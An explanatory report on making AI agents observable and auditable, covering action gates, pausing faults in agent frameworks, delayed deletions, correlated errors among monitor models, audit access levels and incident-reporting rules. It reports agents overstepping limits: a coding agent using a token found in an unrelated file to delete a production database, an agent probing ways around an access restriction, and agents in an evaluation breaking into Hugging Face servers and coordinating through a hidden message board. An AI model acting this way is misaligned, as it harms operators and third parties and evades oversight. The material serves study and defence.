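Nian and colleagues argue that even when a gate stops bad actions in advance, records are still needed for a later audit, because a blocked action needs an explanation, an allowed one needs a trace, and a human override needs a source. The email run supports their argument, since the gate worked exactly as the company had configured it and the disclosure still went ahead. The gate's list of blocked actions would show one success and no failures, so somebody has to examine the calls it allowed to find out how much it lets through.

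The objection is partly right for simple rules. If every email must pass the gate, and the gate reliably blocks account numbers, an auditor can confirm that the gate was running and spend little time searching sent mail for them. The auditor's time is better spent on the rules the gate cannot check and on the approvals people gave. An audit also cannot recall an email, so an operator that had to choose between a gate and an audit for an irreversible action would do better with the gate. Operators rarely have to choose, because a gate like Aegis produces a signed record as it works.

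### Pausing an agent

Pausing an agent should stop all further action until a person decides how to proceed. Khan divided this expectation into four requirements: no action takes effect while the run awaits approval, a rejected action never happens, resuming does not repeat an action, and nothing further happens once the software has reported a cancellation or timeout. None of the six frameworks met all four.

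The most serious fault involved parallel actions. Suppose the agent asks to email Dana Reed, which requires approval, and in the same step messages the delivery firm with the same details. The framework holds the email and reports that the run is waiting, but still sends the message to the delivery firm. If P. Lin then rejects the email, Daniel Reed's address has already left the company. Khan found this fault in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, including the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft's Agent Framework. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for feedback only after a tool has run. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, LangGraph, all 577 actions scheduled alongside the approval request took effect during the pause.

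Those tests used no AI model, so they show what the software permits, not how often the fault occurs. When Khan connected real models to unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked an action in this way. Khan had written the tasks to make parallel actions possible. In more natural episodes from a customer service benchmark, the models made one change at a time and the fault did not appear, although a planted instruction could trigger it.

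Other faults affect stopping and resuming. In both versions of LangGraph, an action taken before a pause ran again when the run resumed, so a customer might receive the same email twice. In each of the six frameworks, at least one kind of tool could complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Li and colleagues found a related problem in coding agents. A background task's identifier refers to a wrapper around the process, and the process itself can keep running after the task is reported as stopped.

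Khan's remedy is a separate gate, outside the framework, that every action must pass. In the tests it blocked all the measured faults and added about a millisecond to each change, but it works only if no action can take another route. The company can apply the same idea with ordinary tools. In an emergency, it can disable the agent's mailbox and database login as well as pressing the stop button in the harness. It should rehearse this during a run to see which actions still get through. It also needs someone to check what the agent left half done.

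### Undoing what it did

Stopping an agent can't recall an email it has already sent, such as the one to Dana Reed. If an action is hard to reverse, a system can delay it instead. *Kairos* (2026) puts an agent's file changes in a temporary copy and holds outgoing requests before they leave the system. A monitor can then judge the result before applying or discarding it, which is easier than judging each step as the agent proposes it. If the monitor refuses an action, it has to tell the agent, which may otherwise carry on as though the action had succeeded.

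A mail server could similarly hold every message from an agent for ten minutes. That would have helped if Lin had noticed the mistake right after approving draft 2, but nobody noticed until Dana Reed complained the next day. Delays work better for deletions, because keeping the data for another two days harms hardly anyone and the owner will usually notice quickly that it is gone. Without a delay or a protected copy, the loss can be permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, so the show could not air.

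### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before anyone had recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab responded for Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

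The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. According to Crane, it found a Railway access token in a file unrelated to its task and used the token to send a single request, which deleted the production volume in nine seconds.

Accounts differ on how the agent got its access. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, writes that Cursor "was allowed to operate with production-level access", which suggests that someone granted it. Crane and Abdelwahab both write that the agent found a stored token. Their agreement makes this account more credible, because Crane was blaming Railway for much of the loss and Abdelwahab was writing on Railway's behalf. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy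 toggle* (2026) also describes a token "found on a developer's machine". The difference matters less in practice than it sounds, because an agent that can read a file has whatever access the tokens in that file provide.

The token therefore made the deletion possible. PocketOS controlled this permission in the sense that it created the token, but it did so to add and remove domain names and did not know that the token could also delete databases. Crane claims that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted at all. Abdelwahab says that this token had the broadest scope, covering the whole account, and lists narrower ones for a workspace, a project or a single environment within a project. Crane seems to be wrong about environments, but none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is restricted to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway did not make it obvious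 which token to choose.

The deletion took nine seconds, so no record could have stopped it. A record did help establish what happened, since Crane and Abdelwahab published the same command. Crane gives more prominence to the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. The command is much better evidence, because the model generated the confession afterwards, as the Replit agent did with its own.

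Several kinds of gate might have stopped it:

- **Instructions to the model.** Crane writes that Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules prohibited destructive actions that the user had not requested. They failed, as a control that depends on the model can.
- **A gate in the harness.** The agent used curl, a general program for sending web requests, so a gate that watched for a "delete database" tool would have seen only a shell command. Aegis has a pattern for curl followed by a web address and might have flagged the command, along with many harmless downloads. Nobody has tested this. A rule that kept staging agents from contacting Railway's servers would have been simpler and surer, though it would also have prevented legitimate changes to the staging system.
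- **A narrower token.** A token restricted to the staging environment should have led Railway to refuse the request.
- **A delay at Railway.** Every deletion had to pass through Railway's systems, and the agent could not tamper with them, so this was the best place for a check. Railway already held volume deletions for 48 hours when a customer made them in its dashboard, but carried out those that came through its programming interface at once.

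Railway had reason to know about the last of these gaps. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the window to deletions through the programming interface.

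Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and on 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane had earlier written that the volume's backups were gone too and that the latest usable copy was three months old. The article notes that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented on their part in the deletion.

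The case also supports an argument against independent management. The operator was in charge of the token and mismanaged it, and a small company may well make worse decisions about permissions than a specialist supplier would. That is a good reason for suppliers to offer narrow tokens, reversible deletions and safe defaults. But suppliers are not better placed to decide everything, because only PocketOS could say what its domain token was for and which database its customers relied on. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own connection, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". Short-lived tokens would reduce the risk from forgotten files, but a fixed set of tools is less of a safeguard than he suggests, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong database.

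### How much developers make public

An operator choosing an agent would like to know in advance where it pauses and what it can undo. Public documents seldom make this clear. The 63 that Shi and DiFranzo examined consisted of 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They looked for these functions, among others:

| Function | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
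|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent's tools connect it to other systems | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Traces or monitoring | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoints before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The middle column is large partly because the definitions were strict. A promise to keep a "human in the loop" counted as a clear checkpoint only if the document explained when the person steps in and for which actions. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery. Many of the documents mention these safeguards in too little detail for a reader to know how they would work in a particular case.

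There is little reason to describe a complaints procedure in a research paper on how well agents use tools, so the low figures for the 46 papers are not surprising. The other 17 sources were no better on this point, with one clearly describing checkpoints and none clearly describing recovery. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with enough technical detail to analyse, so their sample is not representative of agents in general.

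The counts cover only public documents, and the PocketOS case shows that practice can be better or worse than such documents describe. Crane read in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so he concluded that the data was lost, but Railway had copies elsewhere. He also quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems, but the agent destroyed a production system anyway. Before relying on either kind of statement, an operator can delete a test database and ask the supplier to restore it.

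## What an independent audit can establish

Neither Dana Reed nor Daniel Reed, whose address she received, can test the company that emailed her the way an operator can test a supplier. They depend on someone else to examine the evidence and judge whether the company did what it should have.

### Judgement against a standard

An audit is a judgement, from evidence, about whether something meets a stated standard. An engineer debugging the agent reads the email record to find a fault, while an auditor reads it to decide whether the company kept to a rule. The result can depend on which rule the auditor applies. The email run passes under the company's own two rules, because draft 2 contained no account number and P. Lin approved it. It may well fail under data protection law, because the company sent a man's home address to a stranger. Anyone told that an agent "passed an audit" therefore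 needs to know which standard was used.

An audit can check a claim, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls verification, or assess a practice, which it counts as evaluation. For example, a company might claim that a manager approved every email that contained customer data. A program can test this claim against the records, so an auditor could check all 10 million runs from a year instead of a sample. Evaluating whether a hurried manager's approval is a good enough safeguard takes judgement, and the auditor could find it inadequate even if the claim is entirely true.

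### Independent of whom

An auditor can be independent of the model, the operator, the provider or whoever pays for the audit. Few candidates are independent of all four, as three possible auditors of the email agent show.

| Auditor | Independent of the model? | Of the operator? | Of the provider? | Of whoever pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI model run by the company | Partly, since models share errors | No, the company writes its instructions | Only if it comes from another provider | No, the company can replace it |
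| The company's internal audit team | Yes, if people do the checking | No | Usually | No, the company pays their salaries |
| An audit firm the company hires | Yes, if people do the checking | Mostly | Yes, unless it also works for the provider | No, the company can hire another firm next year |

Nadella asks for only the first of these, validation that is independent of "the intelligence being validated". The internal audit team would meet that standard. The standard is reasonable for an operator that wants to know whether its own agent works, since the operator has no reason to deceive itself. An internal team does little to relieve Dana Reed's worry, which is a different one. Brundage and colleagues consider such teams not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance.

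By the end of 2025, two providers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had also assessed the safety of each other's systems. Each company was independent of the systems it tested and had the skill to test them. But a competitor may want to find faults, and two companies that expect to assess each other again may soften their criticism.

Even an independent auditor can be misled by the evidence. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a different model may rely on the same incomplete record as the first. Likewise, an auditor who sees only the agent's log will miss an email that only the mail gateway recorded. Shi and DiFranzo want public documents to state who checks, what evidence the checker gets, how that evidence differs from what the agent relied on, and what happens when a check fails.

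### Whether models can check one another

Nadella recommends using models to test and verify each other, but he warns that this can produce "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model checks another. The approach is attractive because a second model is cheap to run and is not subject to fatigue, but it helps less if the second model makes mistakes on the same cases as the first.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33 per cent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random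 choice.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did so, even after the researchers controlled for shared company and architecture, which suggests that models' errors may become more alike as models improve. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

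Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so random choice is a weak baseline. The figures also cover only cases where both models are wrong. To judge the value of a second check, an operator needs to know how often the second model errs on the same cases as the first.

Newer studies measure this with an error correlation, ρ, which is 0 when two models' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they make mistakes on exactly the same items. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check labels for online shopping, found an average ρ of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average of 0.206 among ten models that judged pairs of answers.

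Suppose the email company has 1,000 emails that disclose private data, and each of two monitor models misses 100 of them. The number that both miss is

1,000 × (0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9).

| Error correlation | Source of the figure | Emails that both monitors miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated errors | 10 |
| 0.206 | Average in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 29 |
| 0.34 | Different families in *SynthAVE* | 41 |
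| 0.53 | Same family in *SynthAVE* | 58 |
| 1 | Identical errors | 100 |

With a model from another family, the company would miss 41 disclosures instead of 100. That is still four times as many as it would expect if it assumed the errors were unrelated. Nobody measured these correlations on private data in emails, so the company's own figure could be higher or lower.

Adding more models soon stops helping. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) credits Kohli with a formula for how many independent judges a panel of k correlated ones is worth:

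effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that figure above about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.391). All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such item. An auditor who treated a unanimous vote as almost certainly correct would have been wrong on all 51.

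Different models seem to find different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the errors that AI reviewers found in the same material. Two sessions with one model shared 52 to 62 per cent of their findings, while sessions with different models shared 37 to 46 per cent. Starting the same model afresh, without showing it the original request, made no clear difference. The paper presents the lower overlap between different models as descriptive support, because overlap also falls when models find different numbers of errors.

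A reviewer can also repeat a mistake from what it reads. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) discusses agents that test the software they write. If an agent misunderstands the task, its tests confirm the misunderstanding. A second agent's tests may do the same if it has read the first agent's code or explanation. A second model given draft 2 and the surname search results might find the address in those results and approve the email. If it received Dana Reed's entry in the customer directory instead, it could spot the wrong address.

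*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence for cross-checking. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, a model of the same size from another family detected wrong answers as well as a much stronger model did. On open-ended trivia questions, the stronger model did better. These results are compatible with correlated errors. When two models disagree about a fact, at least one is wrong and a person should check, but models that agree may have made the same mistake.

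*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* adds that an average can hide the cases where an extra check matters. A check that rarely changes the outcome may still be valuable if it changes the close cases, especially when it draws on different evidence. For the email agent, a few lines of code that compare addresses with the directory might add more than a tenth model. Models can find cases for an auditor to examine, but their vote is a poor substitute for the auditor's verdict.

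### What each kind of access allows

The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on what the auditor is allowed to see. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which lets auditors send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access to the model's weights and internal activity. It uses the term outside-the-box access for access to documents, code, training data and internal test results. Auditors of an agent also need its action records.

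| Access | What it could establish about the email agent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | That a test copy discloses an address in certain tests | Whether untried inputs cause worse, and what happened on the day |
| Action records | What the agent did in recorded runs, and whether it kept to rules that the records can settle | Actions outside the record, and why the model wrote what it did |
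| Internal documents and interviews | Whether managers knew of the risk and followed their own procedures | Whether the documents are true, unless other evidence confirms them |
| Weights | More about the model's worst behaviour, since auditors can retrain it and design stronger attacks | How the company used the model |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can mislead auditors, because a system that behaves well on every input they try may still fail on others. Auditors who have the model's weights can search for these failures much more efficiently. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a safety measure has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it.

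But which row of the table describes the most useful access depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. An auditor investigating Dana Reed's complaint would learn much more from seven entries in the action record than from the weights, which contain no trace of P. Lin's approval. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could help a criminal design a weapon would need the weights far more than the company's emails.

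Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the developers of the most capable models. Each higher level involves more time and access, and leaves less to be taken on trust. The paper accompanied the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit institute founded by OpenAI's former policy chief, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

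| Level | Typical length | Main access | Rough cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through an interface, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
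| 3 | Several years | All models in full, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new methods of evasion |

They call the cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable, level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They regard a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as one of the first level 1 audits.

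The levels mainly help readers interpret an auditor's conclusion. A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which is the result of a short search. A level 2 auditor might report that they repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure, which is a finding about what the company did.

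At any level, auditors can accurately describe what they examined and still misjudge the risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may carry them out when a harness divides the work into many tool calls, so an audit of a provider's chatbot reveals little about an agent built on the same model. A new tool or a looser filter can also make a sound audit out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions each finding depends on, and they want the finding to expire when any of those conditions changes.

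Their scheme does not cover companies that only deploy other people's models, such as the email company. They argue that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model. This claim is too strong for many questions that matter to customers. For example, an auditor can establish that a manager approved every email without knowing how the provider trained the model. The argument is stronger for predictions, such as how the agent would respond to an attack that nobody has tried.

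### What an investigator needs after an incident

Some audits investigate a single event, as the outside investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that public reports are inadequate for such investigations because they leave out sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning or browsing history. The paper divides possible causes into three groups. System factors concern how the agent was built, including its training data. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a planted instruction. Cognitive factors are failures in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request.

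To tell these apart, an investigator needs three kinds of information, which Shi and DiFranzo also list in their summary of the work:

- **Activity logs**, including the user's prompts and what the agent did. In the email run, they would show that the search returned two customers.
- **System documentation and access.** The company's standing instructions might tell the agent to use every matching record, which would turn an apparent misunderstanding into obedience. With access to the system, an investigator could change that instruction and run the task again.
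- **Information about the tools.** If the database tool's manual says that it matches on surname alone, the two results were normal behaviour and not a fault in the tool.

An investigator who relied on only one of these could identify the wrong cause. The operator has the logs, the provider has documents about the model, and another supplier may have the tool's records. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend what an incident report should contain and what developers and deployers should keep for investigators who ask for it. The advice on what to keep matters more for a case like Daniel Reed's, because a complaint may arrive long after a company would normally have deleted the logs.

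### New York's audits of hiring tools

A law can require audits and still produce very few. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

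The audit centres on the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no pass mark. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped to build or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but they let the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor.

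For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent). Each employer decides whether its software assists human judgement enough for the law to apply, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

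The New York State Comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

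In that last comparison, two public bodies examined the same companies and reported very different counts. This casts doubt on the idea that requiring a check is enough, and it is also a reason to audit the people who do the checking.

The results about discretion and complaints probably apply to agents too. An operator that may decide whether its agent is "high-risk" has the same incentive as an employer that decides whether the law covers its software. Job applicants seldom know that software rejected them, just as Daniel Reed did not know about the email, so an enforcer that waits for complaints will receive few. The low publication rate is less applicable to agents because it reflects one city's law and an unusual exemption. It also doesn't measure how good the 18 audits were. Hiring tools are easier to audit than agents because the auditor can calculate the ratio from a table of past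 decisions. No comparable number exists for an agent that searches databases, writes emails and changes whenever its model does.

### Who must audit and report at the end of 2026

The most prominent US commitment to outside audits is voluntary. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

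The companies set dates on 3 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the following:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will put technical safety controls in place |
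| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the Accord |

The companies will hire auditors up to a month before they have internal minimum standards for the auditors to judge them against. The auditors have no set date to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could meet the December deadline with an auditor who has access only to its public products. The commitment would mean more if each company published what its auditor can access, which standard the auditor uses and what level of assurance the audit provides. Even so, the commitment could be a useful start, because an auditor who is already in place can press for better standards.

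The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a "conformity assessment" before they go on the market. Under Article 43, providers of most of the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, carry out this assessment themselves. An outside body is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already require outside assessment. Fortune's report that high-risk systems must undergo an external assessment is therefore too broad.

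The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks developers of the most capable general-purpose models to obtain independent external evaluations. Brundage and colleagues observe that this depends on whether developers can find qualified evaluators, and that Meta and the Chinese companies had not signed the Code at the time of writing. Fortune adds that evaluators should get free access to the models. The Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts, whom the developer would not pay.

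Duties to report incidents are more common than duties to commission audits:

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
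| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely |

The first four rules apply to the makers of powerful models or high-risk systems and mostly cover severe harm. California's definition centres on death, bodily injury and increased risk of catastrophe, so the deletion of PocketOS's database would probably not have qualified. Article 73 and the Act's logging rules will have little effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

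Only the GDPR would be likely to apply to the email company, if it operates in the EU. Sending Daniel Reed's address to another customer is a personal data breach, and the 72-hour period would start when the company became aware of it, presumably on reading Dana Reed's complaint. But the company must tell Daniel Reed only if the breach is likely to put him at high risk. The company makes that assessment first, and may not know that he moved to get away from someone.

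### Capture, missing standards and confidentiality

Auditors who depend on the companies they examine may come to see things as those companies do, or decide that a harsh report isn't worth the trouble. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI evaluators have another reason to be lenient, because they need a developer's goodwill to get access to its next model. Paying evaluators the same fee whatever they find doesn't solve this problem.

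Several safeguards from finance could help keep auditors independent: limits on how much revenue comes from one client, a waiting period before an auditor takes a job with a company they have audited, and a ban on selling consulting services to audit clients. In finance, a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees often counts as a threat to the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI auditing would need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. They also estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and many experts in the field own shares in the developers.

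A more thorough remedy is for someone other than the developer to pay the auditor. Insurers would want an accurate picture of the risk, because they bear the cost if the auditor misses something. Regulators could also hire auditors with money from a fund that every developer pays into. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well such arrangements work and do not recommend a particular one. Capture is the objection to outside audits with the weakest answer so far, and the Accord does not improve that answer, because it has each company hire its own auditor.

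The lack of standards is easier to work around. There are no generally accepted criteria for judging a frontier developer, let alone an ordinary company's agent, and without criteria an auditor can only offer an opinion. But auditors can start by checking whether companies keep the promises they have already made, such as having a person approve every payment or preventing anyone from editing the logs. This rewards companies for making few or vague promises, but it makes those promises testable, and regulators can turn the more useful ones into requirements for everybody. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers auditors' access, independence and freedom to choose their methods but does not specify how safe a system has to be.

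Companies also object that auditors could leak trade secrets, customers' data or the model's weights. The risk is real, but companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and possible buyers. An auditor of an AI system can work on the company's premises, on a computer the company supplies, and take away only conclusions. Some tests can run inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, which hides the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the company. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in public use.

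Confidentiality does more damage after the audit, when the company publishes a summary and withholds the rest. Readers can't tell whether it removed a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one. In one case, METR read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and stated publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. An auditor could do the same with the email company's full records, which contain other customers' data. Dana Reed would then learn what the auditor concluded about her email and whether the company had withheld anything relevant, without reading anyone else's email.

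## Whether these measures have caught real failures

Observability measures can catch a failure before, during or after the harm. Prevention stops an action before it takes effect, as the gate did with draft 1. Prompt detection means someone notices in time to limit the damage. Reconstruction establishes what happened, but only after the damage is done. It was all the company could do about draft 2 after Dana Reed complained.

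Users reported the deletions at Replit and PocketOS and most of the faults in ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the cases below involve AI developers running their own agents. These companies are both operator and provider, so they can read everything an agent wrote, including its reasoning, and they employ monitoring specialists. Observability should therefore work better for them than for the email company. But their agents are harder to monitor, because some are unreleased models that the companies sometimes test with safeguards switched off.

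### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Tarre (2026) describes the system in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. A monitor model built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each run after it ends, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results. It finishes within 30 minutes and sends suspicious runs to people. Over five months it covered more than 99.9 per cent of the traffic, or tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered the top level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming.

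The monitor caught real failures. In one run, an agent was denied access and tried several ways around the restriction before settling on an approach that complied with it. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged the attempts. After it changed the instructions, similar cases became rarer but did not stop. The monitor reads runs only after they end, so it detected the failures it caught promptly but could not prevent them.

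OpenAI also reports that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. This is weak evidence that the detection rate is close to 100 per cent. If employees had reported ten cases, for example, catching all ten would show only that the rate is at least about 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, by the calculation used earlier for clean tests (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The monitor would have to catch about 300 known cases without a miss to support a rate of at least 99 per cent.

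Even 300 cases would show only how well the monitor detects the kind of problem that employees report. Employees tend to report what they can see, such as a missing file or a strange message, and those problems are probably easy for a monitor to detect too. Suppose 100 runs contain serious misbehaviour, which is obvious in 40 and well hidden in 60. A monitor that catches all the obvious cases and none of the hidden ones misses 60 per cent. But if employees report ten of the obvious cases, it will have flagged all ten.

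The absence of top-level alerts has the same weakness, since it reflects only what the monitor flagged, not what the agents did. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary traffic. The monitor scored perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI says this test was easier than real use in several ways.

If there were 30 million runs, the 0.1 per cent missing from the coverage figure could be up to 30,000 runs. These are mostly from unusual or local setups, so they are not a random sample. More importantly, the figure covers only internal coding. OpenAI also runs agents to train and evaluate its models, and it later wrote that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had historically focused on coding rather than this research work. The most serious incident of the year began in the research environment.

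As of June, METR's running list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, included 25 incidents in which an agent had both knowingly exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. In five, the agent had taken steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all of these incidents if companies applied it.

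### Six weeks of warnings

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

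The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had begun leaving each other notes on one of OpenAI's internal services, which became a shared message board. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August shows how much evidence the company had before and after the breach:

| Date | Evidence OpenAI had | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the board or see its significance |
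| 27 June | A security tool reported a scan of the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
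| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Preserved files contained Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the companies connected their investigations |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The first came 46 days before the breach, and OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response.

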